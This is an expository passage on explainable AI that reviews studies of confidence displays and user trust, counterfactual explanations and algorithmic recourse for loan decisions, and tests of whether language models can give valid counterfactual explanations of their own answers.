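Even a well-calibrated figure helps only if people act on it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 people, giving their own answer first and then choosing whether to keep it or use the AI's. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and chose cases evenly across confidence levels from 50% to 100%.

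When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the figures switched to its answer more often than people who did not see them. When it was below 60%, they seemed to switch less often. People who did not see the figures relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

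Their final answers were no more accurate, however. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were even on the cases where its confidence was lowest. If, for example, the AI is right on 55% of its low-confidence cases and a person is right on 50%, a person who overrides it on those cases will do slightly worse. A warning that the AI may be wrong improves the decision only if the person can do better on that case, for instance by using information the AI lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by withholding marital status from the AI and telling participants so, but this made little difference, perhaps because the AI was almost as accurate without that information.

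In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of SHAP scores instead of a confidence figure, with orange bars for attributes that suggested a high income and blue bars for those that suggested a low one. They switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence, just like people who saw only the prediction. Nine is very few, but the group that saw confidence figures was equally small and did change its behaviour. Participants could tell from the chart that a prediction was doubtful if the orange and blue bars nearly cancelled out, but they had to add up the bars to see this, whereas the confidence figure showed it directly.

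### What readers infer from the text alone

Chatbots often show no confidence figure, so readers have to judge from the wording how reliable an answer is. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. Participants read a question and a language model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o for trivia.

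| Model | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers' estimates were only a little better than guessing, and their calibration was much worse than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' token probabilities contained information about likely errors, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

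A second experiment varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone.

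People trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and that less than "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match. Readers' calibration and ranking were both better in those cases. This is good evidence that matched wording would help, although the researchers selected from existing data and did not run a new trial. As in the census experiment, people's own answers did not become more accurate, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

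In the cautious explanations, the models also made up reasons to match how sure the researchers had told them to sound, and readers could not see this. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The doubt in such an explanation may be justified even when the reason given for it is false.

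### What does "85% confident" mean?

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) began *When Should I Trust This?*, a study of how people interpret a chatbot's confidence, by interviewing eight users aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads 85% this way has no reason to look further, unlike someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error. Several people switched between interpretations during a single interview.

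In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence level was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources it cited.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or dosing a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some people saw only the answer, while the others also saw one of five displays: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the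 answer and the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was right, and rated the chatbot again.

The displays had small effects on the first ratings. The label produced the highest initial trust and the percentage the lowest, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Among people who saw some form of confidence, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 when the confidence shown was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. A low-confidence display therefore lowered ratings by about as much as an error did, which mostly shows how little people noticed the errors.

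Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of confidence display no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or overall impression, while correctness had a very large effect. This is expected, because someone who knows whether an answer is right doesn't need an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Confidence displays may still be useful in ordinary life, where people aren't told the correct answer soon afterwards.

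The experiment also could not show whether an accurate display helps people catch errors, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers. Participants rated a single screenshot and had no decision to make. Trust fell further after high-confidence displays than after low-confidence ones, and Warren and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer cautious figures. The larger fall may be partly because trust ratings started higher.

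### Confidence for each word, step or answer

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so a more detailed display seems an obvious improvement. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, all of whom had used language models before and none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, whose answers were right for four of them. Everyone saw the same answers and could follow the links in them or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no measure of doubt. The others saw one of three displays:

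- **Per answer:** a bar showing how uncertain the model said it was about the whole answer.
- **Per step:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage based on the model's own statement.
- **Per word:** red shading based on token probabilities, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
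|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Per answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
| Per step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Per word | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

Per-word shading made people agree with the AI about six percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong, so it did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the rest of the answer look safe. Token probabilities are also a poor guide to individual facts. A model that splits its probability between "physician" and "doctor" gives each a low probability, even if all its likely answers agree on the medicine, while a wrong dose with a high probability stays unshaded. Some participants found the shading helpful for deciding what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

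Showing confidence for each step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it sharply reduced how much they checked outside sources. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. Reading it may have felt like checking because it set out arguments on both sides, but the same model had produced the answer, the arguments and the percentages. These participants were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no measure of uncertainty.

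No display had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not correct the calibration of the model's figures, so better figures might have worked better. The three displays also differed in more than their level of detail. One used token probabilities and two used stated percentages, and their formats were a bar, a diagram and coloured text. The results are a good reason to test a detailed display before adopting it, but they do not establish that detail itself caused the changes.

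### A figure without a reason

A confidence figure doesn't give the reason for a decision, even when it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 90% of the X-rays with a certain hospital's tag show pneumonia. A model that uses only the tag can predict pneumonia with 90% confidence for each of them and be right 90% of the time. The figure would not show an inspector that the model had not used the image of the lungs, or that it would fail at a hospital with different tags.

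Two cases can also have the same confidence figure but call for different actions. The two loan applicants who scored −1.4 both get 0.80 confidence in refusal, although only one has any debt to pay off.

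## How are counterfactual explanations and what-if tools built, and what do they leave out?

A counterfactual explanation describes a different version of the application that the lender would have approved. This shows a refused applicant what to change, which the lender's 80% does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, and they argued that none of this requires explaining how the model works internally.

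### Searching for the nearest approval

To train a network, software keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues turn this around. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a chosen target:

minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed input, f the model and y′ the target output. The first term penalises the gap between the model's output and y′, and the second penalises the distance between x′ and x. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

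The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. If five applicants earn 25, 35, 40, 50 and 70 thousand, the median is 40. Their distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 10 and 30, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count as small if people commonly differ by that much.

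Suppose the lender's applicants have spreads of 10 for income, 5 for debt and 3 for years in the job. The refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and 2 years in the job. Their z is −1.4, and they need at least 0 to be approved.

| Change | New z | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income to 47.5 | 0 | Approve | 17.5/10 = 1.75 |
| Time in job to 9 years | 0 | Approve | 7/3 = 2.33 |
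| Debt to 4 and income to 37.5 | 0 | Approve | 8/5 + 7.5/10 = 2.35 |
| Debt to 0 | −0.2 | Refuse | 12/5 = 2.40 |

The nearest approval changes only income. Changing income by one unit of distance raises z by 0.8 (10 × 0.08), compared with 0.6 for years and 0.5 for debt, so using either of the others for part of the increase would make the total distance longer. Wachter and colleagues chose a distance that adds up absolute changes because it tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. If each change were squared before adding, the nearest approval would change all three features, to an income of about 39, a debt of 9.2 and 4 years in the job.

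This choice made a large difference in their own example. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search mostly changed the earlier grades, because these vary over a much narrower range than exam scores. One student would have needed a grade average of −1.6 and another 8.4. With the weighted distance, the grades stayed the same, and the first student would have needed an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

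The search also treated race as an ordinary number, returning values such as 0.3 and −0.4 even though the data coded it as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. The counterfactuals for both black students then included changing their race to white, while none of the white students' counterfactuals changed race. This is useless as advice, but it gives an auditor good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race.

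### Valid, minimal and feasible

A counterfactual is valid if the changed input changes the system's decision. The search doesn't guarantee this. If the software uses z as the output and 0 as the target, setting λ to 1 produces an income of about 39.7, and setting it to 100 produces about 47.4. The lender would refuse both. The software therefore has to run the final answer through the whole system, including the decision module. If the lender also refuses anyone with under three years in their present job, an income of 47.5 is not enough. The nearest valid answer becomes three years in the job and an income of 45, at a distance of 1.83.

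Minimality means the change is no larger than necessary. An income of 60 would be valid but not minimal. Combining less debt with more income is harder to classify. It isn't the nearest approval, but it has no unnecessary part, since the lender would refuse an applicant who made only one of the two changes.

Whether a change is feasible depends on the applicant's circumstances, which the distance doesn't take into account. Reaching nine years in the job means waiting seven years, and reaching an income of 47.5 requires a 58% raise. Someone with savings might find it easiest to clear the whole debt and earn an extra 2.5. This also brings z to 0, but its distance of 2.65 is greater than that of any approval in the table.

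All these answers are correct, and there are infinitely many more, because any combination of changes that adds 1.4 to z will work. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that counterfactuals can give different types of reason, some necessary and some sufficient, and that nearly all existing methods produce just one type. For this applicant, an income of 47.5 is sufficient but not necessary, since nine years in the job would also be enough. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) notes that when there are more than two possible outcomes, the software must also choose which alternative to aim for.

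People don't reliably prefer the nearest counterfactual. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the workers preferred the nearest one in only 63.81% of cases. The researchers then studied 41 people over two days in realistic credit scenarios and built a two-stage model of how they chose. The model predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy, which suggests that people's choices follow a pattern that a standard distance measure doesn't capture.

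### Offering several answers

One response is to give the applicant a choice. DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, searches for several counterfactuals at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, minimise:

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

For the lender's model, the miss is max(0, 1 − z). It falls to zero at z = 1, a probability of about 0.73, so it leaves a margin above the threshold without pushing the answer towards certainty. Diversity is the determinant of a grid of numbers, in which the entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals at distance D, this works out as:

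diversity = 1 − 1 / (1 + D)²

Two identical answers score 0 for diversity. Incomes of 47.5 and 48.5 have a distance of 0.1 and score 0.17, while "income of 47.5" and "9 years in the job" have a distance of 4.08 and score 0.96. After the search, the software can undo small changes to numerical features if the decision stays changed without them.

Mothilal and colleagues tried DiCE on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. One input described a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education and a service job. One of the four answers gave her a doctorate, self-employment and an age of 34. Another made her a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Both show something about the model, but she could act on only the first, which would take 12 years. Users can rule out such answers by fixing features or limiting their range, and can give more weight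 to features that are hard to change.

Across four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's answers were valid, even when the researchers requested ten at a time. The answers were further from the original input than those of methods that ignored diversity. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) later found 100% validity on two credit datasets, but as little as 68% on hospital triage data. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still describes DiCE as well suited to finance and healthcare. It also covers CFNOW, which handles tables, images and text by first finding any input that changes the decision and then improving on it.

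### From a realistic case to an action

Some methods try to avoid absurd combinations by learning what real cases look like. *Towards Actionable Explanations from Black-Box Decision-Making Systems* (Koyejo, 2019) proposes first modelling the distribution of the data, then finding the smallest set of changes that would improve the person's outcome. But even a realistic change may not be one the person can make. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) points out that many people may resemble an applicant but have a better credit score, although nobody can directly change their own score.

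Recourse is a change that a person can actually make to obtain a different decision. Karimi and colleagues argue that finding it requires a causal model, meaning a set of equations that describe how changing one feature affects others. In their example, a bank lends if salary + 5 × savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. A standard search would suggest a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary:

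savings = 0.3 × salary + U

U covers everything else that affects this person's savings. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out U from the applicant's present figures: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Change the salary, say to $85,000.
3. Recalculate savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The bank's total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The standard search returned a raise of $25,000 because it held savings fixed.

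A valid counterfactual can also fail when changing one feature causes another to change. Karimi and colleagues credit Barocas and colleagues with pointing out that moving to a better-paid job changes both income and length of employment. Suppose the lender's applicant follows the nearest counterfactual and moves to a job that pays 47.5. Their time in the job drops to zero, so z is −0.4 and the lender refuses them again. To be approved, they would have needed a job that pays 52.5.

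Some features, such as race, can't change. Some, such as a credit score, can change only as a result of something else, and some, such as a bank balance, can be changed directly. Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of end states and use the equations to calculate the consequences. For a 32-year-old man in the German credit data, a standard search in effect recommended waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which they scored as 42% less effort. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the standard advice required on average 39% more effort than theirs with one model and 65% more with another.

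These savings are less impressive than they sound, because the method minimises the same cost used in the comparison, and Karimi and colleagues prove that it can never do worse if the causal model is right. They fitted that model to the data with simple linear regressions, so any errors in the model would carry over into the advice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) addresses this problem with a probabilistic approach for cases where the true equations are unknown.

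DiCE offers an easier precaution, discarding counterfactuals that break known rules. Mothilal and colleagues used the rules that people get older while they study for a degree and can't lose a degree they have. More than a third of the census counterfactuals that changed someone's education broke at least one of these rules.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided using a causal model. They considered accurate causal models very hard to build and to explain to the public, and saw counterfactuals partly as a way for people to spot mistakes in the data held about them. This defence works for an applicant who is told that an income of 47.5 would have been enough and replies that they already earn 50, but not for someone deciding whether to change jobs.

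### Trying changes by hand

With a what-if tool, the user makes the changes. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google program that needs only a trained model and some sample data. The user selects a case, edits any of its values and runs the model again to see the new score and how much it changed.

In one example, a neural network scored a census record at 0.336 for high income, and so classified it as low. The person had capital gains of $3,411, and raising this to $20,000 lifted the score to 0.991. The tool can also find the most similar real case with the other outcome, which here was someone slightly younger who worked longer hours and had no capital gains. A third display, which plots the score as one feature varies over its whole range, showed why both larger and smaller gains could go with a higher score. The network had learned to treat large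 gains as a sign of high income and small gains as a sign of low income, while zero, the value for 90% of people, was weak evidence either way.

One advantage of real cases is that their features are certain to occur together. But the nearest real case may be far from the one being explained, and it may differ in ways that had nothing to do with the decision. In the census example, the user needed the plot to learn what the difference in capital gains meant.

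Wexler and colleagues also describe a researcher who used the tool on a model already in production. After editing some cases by hand, the researcher noticed that the plot for one supposedly important feature was flat for every case. A bug that had gone unnoticed for some time was keeping the feature from reaching the model. Users can change the decision threshold as well as the inputs, so the tool covers at least that part of the decision module.

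The researcher succeeded by knowing which feature should matter. Wexler and colleagues first hoped to reach journalists and activists, but their tool required a trained model and a dataset, so its audience was more technical. Less expert users may not know what to try, and in the 2009 exercise experiment, people who used a what-if tool learned no more than people who got no explanation.

Automatic search and manual exploration partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Software can test thousands of combinations, but it ranks them by a distance measure chosen by someone other than the applicant. The applicant may not know which combinations to test, but does know about their own savings and next year's raise. They might try clearing the debt, see the probability rise to 0.45, and then find that an extra 2.5 of income is enough for approval. A nearest-first search would rank that option below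 the other approvals in the table.

### What the advice takes for granted

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan list the conditions that such advice depends on in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). The recommended change must correspond to something a person can do, as the job example showed. It must also make sense to compare features using only their distribution in the training data. The lender's distance measure treats three more years in a job as equal to ten thousand more in income because those are the typical spreads, but an applicant may find one far harder than the other.

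Counterfactual advice also assumes that a feature matters only for the decision at hand. Someone who empties their savings to pay off a debt may get the loan and then be unable to pay for a car repair. The advice also assumes that the model is monotonic, meaning that if some increase helps, a larger one does too. The census network is not monotonic, since raising a person's capital gains from zero to a few thousand dollars might lower their score. A partial remedy is to state a range instead of a single value, such as "any income from 47.5 upwards". *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) argues that ranges could tell people more about a model's decisions.

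Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also object that these explanations give decision makers unchecked power, because the lender can choose which of many true statements to give. "You needed 9 years in the job" is as true as "you needed an income of 47.5", but it might persuade an applicant to give up. Returning a varied set of explanations reduces this power, and letting applicants say what they can change reduces it further. A what-if tool would reduce it most, but it would also reveal more of the lender's model. If the tool displayed exact probabilities, anyone who knew the form of the lender's formula could work out all of it from four well-chosen queries. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan describe a general tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

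### Misleading models and advice that expires

Mothilal and colleagues say counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because they report its actual outputs, whereas LIME reports an approximation. This is right for any single counterfactual that the software has checked, but a developer can still make a set of true counterfactuals misleading. Slack and colleagues, who had already shown how to fool LIME and SHAP, demonstrated in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that developers can build models so as to manipulate the counterfactuals that common methods find, including DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method.

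An auditor can run the system to confirm that each answer is valid, but this won't reveal whether a much smaller change would also have worked. Slack and colleagues call for methods that guarantee the best answer and for counterfactuals that stay similar when the input changes slightly. Some methods of the first kind exist, such as one Karimi and colleagues describe that uses logical solvers to guarantee how close its answer is to the nearest possible one. Slack and colleagues attacked only neural networks, so their results don't show whether decision trees or rule lists are equally vulnerable.

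Honest advice can also go out of date. Suppose the lender retrains its model after a bad year and the constant in the formula moves from −3.0 to −3.3. An applicant who has meanwhile raised their income to exactly 47.5 now has a z of −0.3, and the lender refuses again. The nearest counterfactual is especially fragile because it lies right on the threshold. An income of 51.25 would still have been enough after the change, but would have been harder to reach. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves that, in general, the less effort recourse takes, the greater the risk that a model update will invalidate it. In its experiments, updates prompted by newer data, data from other places and corrected data could all invalidate the advice, even when a causal method had produced it.

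Researchers have responded by looking for advice that will still work if the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which searches for such advice. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) trains the classifier and its counterfactual generator together, so that the advice provably still works after small changes to the model.

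The restriction to small changes is important. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared methods on four datasets under eight kinds of model change, and found that guarantees for limited changes to a network's weights do little to predict what happens after retraining. It also found that published robustness scores are not comparable, and that a score is misleading unless it is reported with how often the method returns an answer and how large a change it requires of people. A method could score well by answering only the easy cases or by recommending very large changes to everyone, such as doubling their income. A lender could more simply promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, whatever the new model predicts.

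### Do counterfactuals help people predict a system?

Most people who design counterfactual methods don't test them on users. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review in which only 21% of 117 papers included any user testing. Mothilal and colleagues used a simple program as a stand-in for the reader. It gave each new case the outcome of the most similar example it had been given, and in most settings it imitated the original model better than LIME's formula did. They acknowledge that this can't replace an experiment with people.

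Warren, Keane and Byrne ran a study with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five inputs: units of alcohol drunk, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person had eaten. Participants predicted the app's decision for 40 cases, seeing the right answer after each, and then for 40 more without feedback. During the first 40 cases, one group also read counterfactuals, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. A second group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a third read only that he was over the limit.

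| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved prediction accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over no explanation. Their advantage in accuracy over "because" explanations was not statistically significant, but people found them clearly more satisfying and trusted the app more. The small difference in accuracy is surprising, since a counterfactual contains more information. "Because he drank 4 units" doesn't show where the limit is, but the counterfactual places it between 3 and 4 units for someone like John.

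Whichever explanation they read, people also got better with practice at cases that depended on gender or on having eaten, which have only two values, but not at cases that depended on weight, units or duration. This isn't encouraging for lenders, whose decisions often depend on amounts of money and lengths of time.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) followed this up with four experiments, using the alcohol app and an unfamiliar equivalent that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Participants read 16 decisions with explanations and then judged 16 new cases. In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than "because" explanations, but predicted the app's decisions no better after reading them. Familiarity with the topic affected accuracy more than the type of explanation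 did. Participants were right 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing on either.

In the second experiment, 173 people said what they would do themselves, for example whether they would drive. Overall, the choices of people who had read counterfactuals agreed more often with the app's correct decisions. But counterfactuals led to clearly better choices in only 8 of the 16 cases, and "because" explanations did in 6. Mentioning the bad outcome seemed to help. When someone was under the limit, reading that an empty stomach would have put them over it worked better than the "because" explanation, but the "because" explanation worked better when they were over the limit. A refused loan is a bad outcome, so this result gives no particular reason to expect counterfactuals to work better for explaining refusals.

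The preference for counterfactuals also depends on what people compare them with. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on features. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), which models how users rate 30 counterfactual scenarios, notes that an explanation with only a few small changes may still confuse readers. Predicting satisfaction could help designers discard confusing explanations with little effort, but the alcohol experiments are a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of understanding.

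In their last two experiments, with 370 people, Celar and Byrne tested what happens when the app is wrong by reversing every decision and explanation. For example, the app might say that someone would have been under the limit if they had drunk more. People rated the explanations for alcohol as less helpful than those for chemicals, and afterwards their answers for alcohol matched the app's wrong decisions only 42% or 43% of the time. They evidently relied on what they already knew about drinking. They had no such knowledge of the chemicals, and agreed with the app about half the time. In both domains, counterfactuals were no better than "because" explanations at helping people resist the wrong decisions. People might find occasional errors harder to notice than those of an app that is always wrong.

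## Can a language model explain its own answer when asked?

The searches in the previous section need software that changes an application and runs the system again. If the lender used a language model instead of a formula, the applicant could type "Why did you refuse me?" and read a fluent reply seconds later. This reply is a self-explanation, which is a model's account of its own answer in words. It might list reasons or give a counterfactual, such as "I would have approved you with an income of 45". The next section covers reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

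### How a model writes its explanation

A language model generates the explanation the same way as the answer, by continuing the conversation one token at a time. The conversation now contains the application, the word "refuse" and the applicant's question. No separate component looks up what happened in the network when it produced "refuse". According to the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), self-explanations are therefore unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

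When a language model explains why it refused a loan, it can still draw on the values it computed for the earlier text, so information about the real grounds for the refusal could affect the explanation. But the usual training doesn't ensure that it does. Models first learn to predict text that people have written, and later learn to give answers that are correct or that people rate highly. A model that has learned from thousands of loan refusals can give a typical reason, such as a short credit history, whether or not credit history influenced its own answer.

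*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were fluent and took little computation, but they were not very faithful, and the features they listed as important often didn't match the ones the models changed in their own counterfactuals. Methods that test the model from outside were much more reliable but needed far more computation. Using the self-explanation as a starting point for the outside search reduced the computation and preserved the quality of the explanations.

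### Testing a model's own counterfactual

A list of reasons is hard to check against a large network. A counterfactual is easier, because it predicts what the model will do. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question about some input.
2. The researcher asks it to change the input so that its answer would be different.
3. The researcher gives the changed input to the model in a new conversation and records the answer.

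The new conversation is necessary because the model might otherwise change its answer just to agree with what it has already written.

These steps show whether the counterfactual is valid, but minimality is harder to test because it requires knowing the nearest input that would have changed the answer, and a piece of text can be edited in endless ways. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks with so few possible inputs that they could give the model every one. In the income task, the model judges from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 in the United States in 2018. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible combinations. The model's answers for all of them show the whole of its decision boundary, the line where its answer switches. The answers don't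 have to be right about real Americans, because the counterfactual is a claim about the model.

The second task was to use a house's floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it costs more than $1.5 million. The third was to use a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to judge whether the patient has heart disease.

To measure the distance between two inputs, the researchers divided the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaged the results. Opposite corners of the grid are then at a distance of 1. For each valid counterfactual they calculated:

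overshoot = distance to the model's counterfactual − distance to the nearest input that changes the answer

Suppose the model predicts that a house with 2,000 square feet, 3 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors costs less than $1.5 million. The nearest house it places above that price differs only in having 4,000 square feet. Floor area runs from 500 to 10,000 square feet in the grid, so the distance between the two houses is (2,000 / 9,500) / 4, or about 0.05. If the model instead gives the largest house in the grid as its counterfactual, with 10,000 square feet, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, the distance is about 0.67, which overshoots the nearest valid answer by 0.62. A counterfactual that changed only the floor area, to 2,500 square feet, would be very close to the original but invalid, because the model doesn't place that house above $1.5 million.

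The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They first asked for a counterfactual without other conditions. Separately, they asked for the smallest change that would work, and told the model how they would measure the size of the change.

| Task | Valid when asked freely, average of seven models | Valid when asked for the smallest change, average of seven models | o3's average overshoot when asked freely | o3's validity when asked for the smallest change |
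|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 16% | 50% |
| House price | 96% | 20% | 42% | 40% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 50% | 32% |

When asked freely, o3 produced a valid counterfactual every time, but it overshot by 16% to 50% of the span of the data. In 46% of the cases where it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the grid. A user learns almost nothing about how the model judges houses from being told that the largest one would be expensive.

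When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one too small to alter their prediction. The valid counterfactuals were now very close to the boundary, with an average overshoot of 1% to 2% for o3. No model found the nearest possible counterfactual more than 32% of the time on any task. Proposing too small a change is more dangerous than overshooting. A doctor who reads that the model would have predicted low risk at a slightly lower blood pressure may aim for that blood pressure when treating the patient, even though the model would still have predicted high risk.

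### Why the models missed the boundary

Sensitivity to wording does not explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals. If a model's answers changed with every small difference in wording, no counterfactual could be reliably valid. But when Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income question 50 ways, the model's answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

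The distance measure was not too difficult for the reasoning models either. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, they were right 98% to 100% of the time. The other models were right 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may explain some of their failures.

The most likely problem is that the models did not predict their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while producing counterfactuals. The model calculated distances correctly, but it wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system that it couldn't inspect. It never tried to predict its own answer to the changed input. Instructions to make this prediction, given as part of a six-step plan, raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what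 it would do in a separate conversation.

All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Within this group, though, general ability did not predict validity. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on the income task when asked for the smallest change (67%) and one of the lowest on the heart disease task (23%).

### Larger models and film reviews

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from the same three-step test. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (learned weights), judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and whether one sentence followed from another. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points of validity. The smallest Llama model changed its own verdict on 4% of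 the film reviews, and the largest on 89%.

The 12 points are an average over a wide range and a bad basis for predicting how still larger models will perform. On film reviews, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters already reached 90%, and a model almost nine times as large did no better. Qwen also levelled off between 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

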